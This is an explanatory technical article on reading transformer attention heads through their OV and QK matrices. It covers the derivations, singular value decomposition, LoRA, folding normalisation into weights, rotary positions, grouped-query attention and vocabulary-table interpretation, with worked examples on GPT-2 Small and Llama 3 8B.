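# Reading attention heads through their OV and QK matrices, and what fine-tuning changes in them

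## An attention head as two low-rank matrices

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. GPT-2 Small, a small transformer that researchers often study, has 144 heads. Each head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. To find out what a head does, researchers often multiply these matrices in pairs. The product of the output and value matrices, the OV matrix, determines what the head adds at one position when it draws on another. The product of the query and key matrices, the QK matrix, determines which positions it draws on.

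This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's computations from its weights and internal values. The OV and QK matrices are also a natural place to look for the effects of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), because anyone with the weights from before and after can compute both matrices for each version and compare them.

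### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of about 50,000. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector of length $d_{model}$, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small and 12,288 in GPT-3. Each later layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at position $i$ is called the residual stream, written $x_i$. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities for the next token.

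Attention layers alternate with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A head at "in" could attend to "Tower" and copy the information that the landmark is in Paris. Earlier layers would already have had to put that information into the vector at "Tower", because the token "Tower" alone doesn't refer to Paris. A head therefore moves whatever a position's vector contains by that point, which may be much more than the identity of one token.

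The individual coordinates of a residual-stream vector have no special status. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. If anything in the space carries meaning, it is a direction, and the OV and QK matrices act on directions.

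### From four matrices to two

Vectors are columns, and matrices multiply them from the left. For one head, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have $d_{head}$ rows and $d_{model}$ columns, so they project a residual-stream vector down to the head's much smaller dimension. $W_O$ has $d_{model}$ rows and $d_{head}$ columns, so it maps the result back to $d_{model}$ dimensions.

The usual description of a head begins with a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position that receives information and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for each position that might supply it. The dot product of the two is the attention score. In a model that generates text, position $i$ may draw only on itself and on earlier positions, and a softmax over those scores gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one for each $i$. The head also computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position, averages the values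 with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Each $A_{ij}$ is a single number, and a number can move past a matrix without changing the result. So can the sum, because matrix multiplication is linear. Hence

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The scores simplify in the same way. Writing out the dot product gives

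$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j ,$$

and if $x$ stands for the matrix whose columns are all the residual-stream vectors, the whole attention pattern is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x).$$

This formula omits the constant $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, by which transformers divide the scores before the softmax. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) keeps it in its version of the derivation. The division shrinks every score in the head by the same factor, so it affects how sharply the head concentrates its attention but not which directions in the residual stream matter.

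A reader who knows the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer may object that $W_O$ does not belong to a single head. In that paper the layer stacks the averaged values of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting the large matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer:

$$\left[\,W_O^{1},\, W_O^{2},\, \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \dots$$

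where $r^{h}$ is the averaged value of head $h$. Each head has its own output matrix after all, and the layer's output is the sum of what its heads produce separately.

The four-matrix and two-matrix forms of a head give the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, but queries, keys and values no longer appear in the two-matrix formulas. Nobody would run a model this way, and Elhage and colleagues call the idea "horribly inefficient". The two-matrix form makes the weights easier to read because both matrices act directly on residual-stream vectors, without going through the head's internal coordinates.

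That private coordinate system is also arbitrary. For any invertible $d_{head} \times d_{head}$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues make this point about rotations in any two directly adjacent linear layers. Two heads can therefore have different value and output matrices and still do the same thing, which is a reason to compare the products. A similar freedom exists between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but rotary position encodings, common in recent models, act between them and restrict it.

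### Where a head attends and what it moves

In the formula for $h(x)_i$, the attention pattern $A$ mixes vectors across positions without mixing the coordinates within them, and $W_{OV}$ transforms each vector separately. Elhage and colleagues write the head as a tensor product, $A \otimes W_O W_V$, to show this separation.

They defend treating the QK and OV matrices separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once, every attention pattern is recorded, and the model runs again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The second run skips the softmax, the only non-linear step in a head, so each head is a fixed linear map. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalisation between layers. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses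 the same separation, treating the QK matrix as a bilinear form on a pair of residual-stream vectors and the OV matrix as a linear map once the scores are known.

The condition "for a fixed attention pattern" is needed because, in an ordinary run, a change to $x_j$ changes both the value that position $j$ supplies and the attention it receives. Heads in later layers compute their scores from vectors that include the outputs of earlier heads, so an earlier head's OV matrix can also alter a later head's attention pattern. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, depend on this interaction.

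Because a head's QK and OV matrices act separately, the head can make a specific kind of error. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The attended token is "keep" in both cases, and the OV matrix's output doesn't depend on whether "in" or "at" is attending to it. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they expanded the weights of their one-layer models, which is decent evidence that the separation constrains the trained network and is more than a convenience of notation.

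### Why the rank is at most d_head

Both products are $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ matrices. One of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained had 32 heads of width 128, so its $d_{model}$ was 4,096. Each head's OV matrix therefore has about 16.8 million entries, while the two factors multiplied to produce it have only about one million in total.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can produce as output, which equals the number of independent directions it responds to in its input. In the OV matrix, $W_V$ first reduces the input vector to 128 numbers. $W_O$ then uses those numbers to weight its 128 columns, so every output is a combination of the same 128 vectors, and the rank cannot exceed 128. This means that at least 3,968 of the 4,096 independent input directions have no effect on what the head moves. The QK matrix also has rank at most 128, because a score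 depends on $x_i$ only through the 128 numbers in the query and on $x_j$ only through the 128 numbers in the key.

A trained head need not use the full rank this bound allows. Elhage and colleagues give typical ratios of $d_{head}$ to $d_{model}$ between about 1/10 and 1/100, and conclude that heads can easily write to separate parts of the residual stream without interfering with one another.

### A head with three coordinates

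A head small enough to work out by hand has $d_{model} = 3$ and $d_{head} = 1$. Let

$$W_V = [1,0,0], \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix}0\\2\\0\end{bmatrix}, \quad W_Q = [0,0,1], \quad W_K = [1,0,0].$$

The two products are

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

In this example, the OV and QK matrices are both 3×3 and have rank one. The OV matrix doubles the first coordinate of the attended token and writes the result into the second coordinate of the attending token. The attended token's other coordinates have no effect on the output. The QK matrix gives a score equal to the third coordinate of the attending token times the first coordinate of the candidate. A token with a positive third coordinate therefore attends most to tokens with a large first coordinate, and a token whose third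 coordinate is zero spreads its attention evenly.

Take a text of two tokens with $x_1 = [1,0,0]^T$ and $x_2 = [0,0,1]^T$. The second token scores the first at 1 and itself at 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output at the second position is

$$0.73 \times [0,2,0]^T + 0.27 \times [0,0,0]^T \approx [0,\,1.46,\,0]^T ,$$

which the layer adds to $x_2$, giving about $[0,\,1.46,\,1]^T$.

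If we raise the third coordinate of $x_2$ from 1 to 3, the weight on the first token rises to about 0.95 and the head writes about 1.91, still into the second coordinate. Changing the attending token changes the size of the output but not its direction. This separation is exact only if the attention pattern stays fixed. If we instead double the first coordinate of $x_1$ and leave $x_2$ at its original value, the output doubles from 1.46 to 2.92 when the weight is held at 0.73. If the head recomputes its attention, the score also rises, so the weight becomes 0.88 and the output is 3.52.

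This example also shows that the factors are arbitrary. Setting $W_V = [2,0,0]$ and $W_O = [0,1,0]^T$ gives the same OV matrix, so the two heads produce the same output on every input.

### Origin and conventions

Most later work takes this framework from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They cite earlier papers that contain the same mathematical structure, and describe their own contribution as using it to interpret models. Ferrando and colleagues credit the rearrangement to both Elhage and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues.

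To simplify the transformer, the 2021 analysis dealt mainly with attention-only models of at most two layers, without MLPs, a restriction that Elhage and colleagues describe as a major weakness. It also left out bias terms, the constants that many networks add after a matrix multiplication, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it. These last two omissions mostly just simplify the algebra. Adding a coordinate that always equals one lets the weights absorb the biases, and Ferrando and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no attention biases.

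The framework omits MLPs, but its formulas for a single head hold in any transformer of this design, because an MLP can influence the head only by changing the vectors $x_j$ that it receives. In a one-layer attention-only model, the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ also gives the complete effect of attending to a given token on the output logits. It doesn't in a full model, where later MLPs can change the logits further in response to the head's output.

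Papers use the term "OV circuit" for two different products. Ferrando and colleagues use it for $W_{OV}$ itself and call the longer product, with the embedding and unembedding attached, the full OV circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls the longer product the OV circuit. The longer product has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it 2.5 billion entries.

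The order of multiplication also varies. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) writes $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^T W_K$, as here. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows and write $W_V W_O$ and $W_Q W_K^T$, as does the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), and McCormick (2025) uses the label $W^{VO}$. Under the row convention, every weight matrix is the transpose of its column counterpart, so $W_V W_O$ is the transpose of the OV matrix used here, while $W_Q W_K^T$ is the same QK matrix. Anyone who copies code from one convention to the other without transposing the OV matrix will mistake its inputs for its outputs.

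*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK side already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV side opaque, since the value vector is a dense list of numbers that need not match anything a person could name. That is fair for the pattern $A$, which belongs to one text. But $W_{QK}$ is a fixed set of weights that produces a pattern for every text, and plotting a few patterns does not show what it would do on the rest.

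### Singular values, fine-tuning and LoRA

The usual tool for looking inside such matrices is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots ,$$

in which the vectors $v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the vectors $u_k$ likewise, and the strengths $\sigma_k$, called singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Applied to a vector, each piece measures how much of $v_k$ the vector contains, multiplies by $\sigma_k$, and outputs that amount of $u_k$. For an OV matrix, $v_k$ is a read direction and $u_k$ the write direction that goes with it. A QK matrix has no output vector, and there $u_k$ applies to the attending token and $v_k$ to the candidate, with the score being the sum of $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$. *Finding Interpretable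 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) decomposes the QK matrix in this form, with no more pieces than the head's inner width allows. In the three-coordinate head the OV matrix has a single piece, with read direction $[1,0,0]^T$, strength 2 and write direction $[0,1,0]^T$. Flipping the sign of both directions in a piece leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of one direction alone means nothing. Keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values gives a simpler matrix that approximates the original.

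Fine-tuning takes a model that has been pre-trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on something more specific, by convention with far less computation. The training signal can come from new data, such as trivia questions with answers, or from human ratings of the model's outputs. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Each weight matrix goes from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$, where the weight change $\Delta W$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) observe in *LoRA* that fully fine-tuning GPT-3 would mean storing another 175 billion numbers for each new task.

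Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps $W_0$ fixed and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA ,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows (this $A$ has nothing to do with the attention pattern), and $r$ is much smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. A constant $\alpha/r$ scales the addition, which reduces the need to retune other settings when $r$ changes. After training one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues reported that an $r$ of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full dimension is 12,288. Adapting only the query and value matrices with $r = 4$ cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They left the MLPs untouched, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA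 as a method that adds such a pair to every linear layer.

A head's OV and QK matrices have low rank because the head is narrow, regardless of training, whereas LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix to a low rank chosen by the person running the training. Hu and colleagues also treat a layer's query matrix as one $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ block that covers all the heads, and do the same for the key and value matrices. To find out what a LoRA update did to one head, a researcher has to extract that head's share of each block before computing its OV or QK matrix.

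## Building the two matrices from a model's weights

For each layer, a published model's weight file stores one query, key, value and output matrix covering all the heads, and the parameters of a normalisation step that rescales each residual-stream vector before the heads use it. A researcher has to build each head's OV and QK matrices from these weights. This means taking the parts of each matrix that the head uses, accounting for the normalisation and any biases, and decomposing the product without multiplying it out. The sizes below are for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. It has 32 layers, a $d_{model}$ of 4,096, and 32 heads of width 128 in each layer.

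### Slicing the stored weights

In the usual storage format, the query and output matrices are both 4,096 × 4,096. Counting from zero, head $h$ uses rows $128h$ to $128h+127$ of the query matrix and the same-numbered columns of the output matrix. The key and value matrices have only 1,024 rows, because four query heads share each key head and each value head. Head $h$ uses the key and value heads numbered $h/4$, rounded down.

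The storage format varies between models. GPT-2's files pack queries, keys and values into a single 768 × 2,304 matrix and store the transpose of the layout just described. TransformerLens, an open-source library that many interpretability researchers use, slices the weights by head in the same way, then transposes every slice into the row convention. Most files also hold 16-bit numbers, which one should convert to 32 bits before multiplying.

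### Folding in the normalisation

Llama uses a normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides each residual-stream vector $x$ by $s$, the root mean square of its coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$. The scale is the same for every token, so it can move into the weights. If $D_\gamma$ is the diagonal matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal, the products become

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V D_\gamma, \qquad W_{QK} = D_\gamma W_Q^T W_K D_\gamma .$$

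Some models, including Gemma 2, store $\gamma - 1$ instead of $\gamma$, so one has to add the one back first.

GPT-2 and other older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias $\beta$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) gives the folding for this case. Each matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream becomes $W D_\gamma C$ and its bias $b$ becomes $W\beta + b$, where $C = I - \frac{1}{d_{model}}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ subtracts the mean. One can also replace $W_O$ with $C W_O$, since every later normalisation removes the mean. RMSNorm doesn't remove it, so centring $W_O$ would change a Llama model's behaviour.

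The division by $s$ stays outside the matrices because $s$ differs from token to token. For the OV matrix, it affects only the size of the vector each token supplies. The attention score, $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j / (s_i s_j)$, is divided by both tokens' values of $s$. Since $s_i$ is the same for all the tokens that token $i$ can attend to, it affects only how sharply the head concentrates its attention, but $s_j$ can change which of them scores highest. From here on, $x$ means the vector after this division.

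Folding leaves the model's output unchanged but can greatly change the results of analysing its weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small using Elhage and colleagues' Composition Score, which measures how strongly a later head uses an earlier head's output. The score is the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the norm of each matrix. They listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each of the later head's query, key and value inputs, 60 pairs in all. After folding and centring, only 16 of the 60 remained on the lists (one for queries, four for keys and 11 for values). With a second measure, which compares the subspaces the weights span and ignores singular values, 57 of 60 remained. This suggests that folding barely moved the subspaces but changed the relative strengths of the directions within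 them, which the SVD uses to rank those directions. The scale enters the QK product twice and the OV product once, which may partly explain why the query and key lists changed most.

Researchers can use folded or unfolded weights without noticing which they have. Before version 3.0, released in April 2026, TransformerLens folded and centred weights by default. The new loader in version 3.0 keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for this processing. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 4.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. An analysis ported from the old loader to the new one can therefore run without errors but use different matrices.

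### Biases

Llama 3 has no attention biases, but Qwen2, a model family from Alibaba, adds them to queries, keys and values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, absorb them with the constant coordinate mentioned earlier. If $\bar{x}$ is $x$ with a 1 placed in front, then

$$q_i^T k_j = \bar{x}_i^T\, [\,b_Q \;\; W_Q\,]^T\, [\,b_K \;\; W_K\,]\, \bar{x}_j .$$

The enlarged QK matrix has one extra row and column. Its rank is still at most $d_{head}$, because the score still passes through $d_{head}$ numbers on each side. Multiplying it out gives four terms:

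$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^T W_Q^T b_K \;+\; b_Q^T W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q^T b_K .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every candidate $j$, so the softmax cancels them, and in a model without rotary positions the key bias has no effect. The third term matters because it raises or lowers a candidate's score regardless of which token is attending.

The value bias is simpler because attention weights add up to one, so it contributes the same vector, $W_O b_V$, at every position. One can add that vector to the output bias. Ahmad and colleagues divide the output bias, which belongs to the whole layer, equally among the heads. This split is arbitrary and can raise the rank of the enlarged OV matrix by one. The constant is also arbitrary, since changing it to 10 and dividing every bias by 10 gives the same scores but different singular vectors. Keeping the bias terms separate from the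 matrix avoids both problems.

### The SVD without the large product

At most 128 of an OV matrix's singular values differ from zero, and one can find them from the two thin factors. The tool is the QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix as one with perpendicular columns of length one times a small triangular matrix. (The letters here are $P$ and $T$, to keep $Q$ for queries and $R$ for rotations.) Apply it to $W_O$ and to the transpose of $W_V$:

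$$W_O = P_1 T_1, \qquad W_V^T = P_2 T_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_{OV} = P_1\,(T_1 T_2^T)\,P_2^T .$$

The matrix in the middle is only 128 × 128. If its SVD is $U' \Sigma V'^T$, then the write directions are the columns of $P_1 U'$, the read directions are the columns of $P_2 V'$, and the singular values are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. This is exact because multiplying by $P_1$ or $P_2$ preserves lengths and angles. For the QK matrix, the same steps apply to $W_Q^T$ and $W_K^T$. Any folded scale must already be included in the factors.

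By standard operation counts, the thin method takes about 0.85 billion arithmetic operations for one head, while a full SVD of the multiplied-out matrix takes about 1.5 trillion. For all 1,024 heads of the model, the thin method takes roughly 0.9 trillion operations, fewer than the full SVD takes for one head. At 32 bits per number, the multiplied-out OV matrices of all the heads would fill about 69 gigabytes of memory, while their factors would fill about four. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* stores the two factors and computes eigenvalues, norms and the SVD from them.

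The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can get those of an OV matrix from the small matrix $W_V W_O$. The singular values of $AB$ and $BA$ can differ, however. In the three-coordinate head of the previous section, $W_V W_O$ is zero although the OV matrix has a singular value of 2. Elhage and colleagues reordered a product in this way when computing a norm, and later had to correct a diagram of how heads in different layers interact.

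### Why compare the products

As the previous section noted, an invertible matrix and its inverse can go between a head's two factors without changing their product. With $G$ for that matrix, the OV and QK versions are

$$(W_O G)(G^{-1} W_V) = W_O W_V, \qquad (G^T W_Q)^T (G^{-1} W_K) = W_Q^T W_K .$$

Any biases have to change along with their matrices, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) specifies.

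Suppose each matrix is a single number. A head with $W_O = 2$ and $W_V = 6$ and a head with $W_O = 4$ and $W_V = 3$ have different factors but the same product, 12, so they are identical in function. A third head with $W_O = -2$ and $W_V = -6$ also has a product of 12, although each of its factors has the opposite sign to the first head's.

Engineers make such changes to real models. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates value and output weights to make a model easier to store at low precision. Before rounding, the rotation changes these weights but preserves their product in each head, the OV matrix.

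*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier converse result for attention layers without rotary positions. Suppose two layers give the same output on every input, every factor has full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix. Then the layers have the same number of heads and can differ only in the order of the heads and the choice of $G$ for each pair of factors. The two products therefore discard only information that doesn't affect the layer's output. The rank condition seems realistic, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found that all the attention factors in GPT-2 Small have full rank, though a few singular values are close to zero.

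*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts only one parameter in 64 as arbitrary for a layer with 32 ordinary heads. But the arbitrary part can affect every entry of every factor, so comparing two models factor by factor may show differences that have no effect.

### Rotary positions

Most current models tell a head where tokens are by rotating its queries and keys. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, groups the 128 coordinates of a query or key into 64 pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Only the difference between two positions survives in the dot product, so the score is

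$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. A head now has one QK matrix per distance, which makes 8,192 of them over Llama 3 8B's original context length. The plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the one for distance zero, so strictly it describes only how a token scores itself.

These matrices are closely related. A rotation of one pair by an angle $\theta$ equals $\cos\theta\, I + \sin\theta\, J$, where $J$ is a quarter turn. If $W_{Q,p}$ and $W_{K,p}$ are the two rows belonging to pair $p$, and $\varphi_p$ is its angle per position, then at distance $\delta = j - i$

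$$W_{QK}^{(\delta)} = \sum_{p=1}^{64} \left[\cos(\delta\varphi_p)\, W_{Q,p}^T W_{K,p} + \sin(\delta\varphi_p)\, W_{Q,p}^T J\, W_{K,p}\right].$$

So 128 matrices of rank at most two determine the head's scores at every distance. Computing them requires knowing how the weight file pairs the coordinates. The Hugging Face version of Llama pairs coordinate $k$ with $k + 64$, not with its neighbour.

Rotation also restricts $G$, which now has to commute with $R$ at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair separately meet this condition. For a head of width 128, this leaves $G$ with 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. The OV matrix has no such restriction, because the rotation is not applied to values.

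The restriction means that two heads with the same $W_Q^T W_K$ can behave differently. For example, suppose a head of width two has query $(1, 0)$ and key $(1, 1)$. If $G$ doubles the query's first coordinate and halves its second, the key gets the inverse scaling, so the query becomes $(2, 0)$ and the key $(0.5, 2)$. Both versions give a score of 1 at distance zero, but at a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the original gives −1 and the altered version −4.

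Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use the distance-zero matrix as a stand-in anyway. They point out that the rotation happens inside the head, so at every distance the rank is at most $d_{head}$ and the head can't respond to an input direction that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ map to zero. Their method removes the QK singular directions along which tokens in sample data vary little, and flags the layers with the most to remove. In Llama 2 7B, reducing the four flagged layers this way raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard text collection from 5.47 to 5.58. Reducing four other layers raised it to 8.11. This reasonably supports using the stand-in to find layers whose rank can be reduced, but the test didn't check whether any single pair of singular vectors describes what a head attends to at a given distance.

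### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Each query head still has its own query and output weights, so one can build its QK matrix using the shared key weights and its OV matrix using the shared value weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has 14 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer.

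The resulting matrices are no longer independent. In Llama 3 8B, the four OV matrices of a group can read only from the same 128-dimensional subspace, although they may write to different ones. The group's four QK matrices likewise read candidate tokens through a single shared subspace. A change to one value head changes four OV matrices, so these count as one finding, not four. Yamagiwa and colleagues left the Qwen model out of one analysis because the repeated weights produced many tied scores.

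All the heads in a group must also share the same $G$. This constraint and rotary positions together leave little freedom on the query-key side. The formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* give 1,024 arbitrary parameters there for a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 524,288 for a layer of the same width without grouped heads or rotary positions.

### Normalised queries and keys

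Some recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, apply RMSNorm to each query and key before rotating them. With $g_Q$ and $g_K$ for the learned scales, the score becomes

$$\frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T D_{g_Q} R_{j-i}\, D_{g_K} W_K\, x_j}{r_i\, r_j}, \qquad r_j^2 = \frac{1}{d_{head}}\, x_j^T W_K^T W_K\, x_j ,$$

and $r_i$ has the same form with $W_Q$. The numerator is bilinear as before, and its matrix has an SVD. The whole score isn't bilinear, because the denominator depends on the tokens. As with the earlier normalisation, $r_i$ changes only how sharp the attention is, while $r_j$ differs between candidates and can change their order.

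When queries and keys are normalised, the singular pieces no longer contribute separately to the score. If a candidate's vector gains a component that lengthens its key, $r_j$ rises and every other piece's contribution shrinks. The overall size of the QK matrix also becomes uninformative, because doubling $W_K$ doubles the product but leaves every score unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. A comparison of two heads should therefore remove the overall scale of the numerator's matrix and also compare $W_K^T W_K$, or else measure $r_j$ on real text. The normalisation doesn't affect the OV matrix.

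### Common errors

A short test catches most mistakes in the construction. It runs the model on a few sentences and records each attention layer's normalised inputs, attention scores, attention patterns and output. The scores computed from the QK matrices should match the recorded scores up to rounding. The sum of $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ over the heads, plus any bias, should match the layer's recorded output up to rounding.

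Llama 3 8B's stored query and output matrices are both square, so it is easy to transpose one by mistake. Slicing rows of the output matrix instead of columns raises no error and gives an OV matrix of the right shape and rank, but its outputs are almost unrelated to the model's. Transposing a correctly built matrix swaps its read and write directions but leaves its singular values unchanged, so the mistake won't show in a plot of them. A transposed QK matrix built without rotation still gives every token the correct score for itself, so the test has to include pairs of different tokens.

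If the normalisation scale $\gamma$ hasn't been folded into the matrices, the computed outputs are usually close to the model's but don't match them. Multiplying the recorded inputs by $\gamma$ restores the match, which confirms that the fold was missing. If $\gamma$ was folded in twice, dividing the inputs by $\gamma$ restores the match. The SVD of an unfolded matrix can show a head reading strongly from coordinates that $\gamma$ scales to nearly zero.

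The test can't catch the remaining error, which is misreading a correct matrix. Residual-stream vectors from unrelated texts often share a large common component, and a head's first singular vector may point along it. If so, nearly every token has the same projection onto that vector, whatever the text. In an OV matrix, that singular vector's term then adds nearly the same vector whichever token the head attends to, so it works like a bias. In a QK matrix, if all the tokens the head could attend to have the same projection, the term adds the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it. Sanyal and colleagues note that with rotary positions, the term still leaves a preference for certain distances, regardless of the tokens there.

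Their remedy is to rank each QK piece by its singular value times the geometric mean of the tokens' variances along its query and key directions. This is too strict when every query has the same nonzero projection but the keys vary. The piece then scores zero, even though it still favours some candidates over others for every attending token. Using the singular value times the typical size of the query projections times the spread of the key projections would keep it.

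## Reading what a head writes

An OV matrix has hundreds or thousands of rows and columns, and no single entry means anything. To read it, researchers relate it to something people understand, usually the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by the embedding and unembedding gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every next token. The table suits questions about particular words and is most reliable for heads in the first layer. The table's eigenvalues can be summarized in one number that indicates whether a head tends to copy, which makes it practical to scan every head in a model. The singular value decomposition splits a head into separate directions, and it works better for a head that does several things or one so deep in the model that raw token embeddings no longer resemble its inputs.

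### The vocabulary table

The table is the product

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E ,$$

with one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token the model might predict next. To get the column for "Paris", one takes the embedding of "Paris", applies the OV matrix and converts the result into logits. Each entry is the amount the head adds to one token's logit when it gives all its attention to "Paris", apart from the rescaling before the unembedding. At an attention weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.3 times as much. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences within a column matter, and it helps to subtract each column's mean before comparing columns.

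For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table for one head takes about 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. A single column takes little computation if one multiplies from the right, because $W_V$ immediately reduces the embedding to $d_{head}$ numbers. A researcher can compute columns in batches and keep only the largest entries.

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of their one-layer models this way and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. An attended token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Some of the other large entries come from the way the vocabulary splits words. "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". In some heads the column for the whole name has a large entry for "alph", so a head that attends from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" can complete the name. Another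 entry links "Israel" to "nes", which continues the word "Knesset" when the current token is "K". The OV table doesn't show the current token, so a strange entry may make sense only alongside the QK matrix.

A small entry is harder to interpret than a large one. An association missing from one head's table may still be in the model, because another head attends to the same token and supplies it. Elhage and colleagues also compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they know what each entry means but there are far too many to keep in mind.

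The embedding matrix $W_E$ is a poor stand-in for a head's input in later layers. A first-layer head reads token embeddings, with position information added in some models. A second-layer head reads the residual stream after the first layer has changed it, as Elhage and colleagues point out when they expand their two-layer models. In the Eiffel Tower example, the column for "Tower" shows only what the head would write given that word's embedding, without the information about Paris that earlier layers add. This limitation follows from the architecture, but how much it matters will vary from head to head. One can replace the embeddings with average vectors recorded at the head's layer on real text, but the table then depends on the text chosen.

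### Eigenvalues and copying

An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative weights, which divide the tokens into two sets, such as singular and plural words. With a positive $\lambda$, attending to a token in one set tends to raise the logits of that set and lower those of the other.

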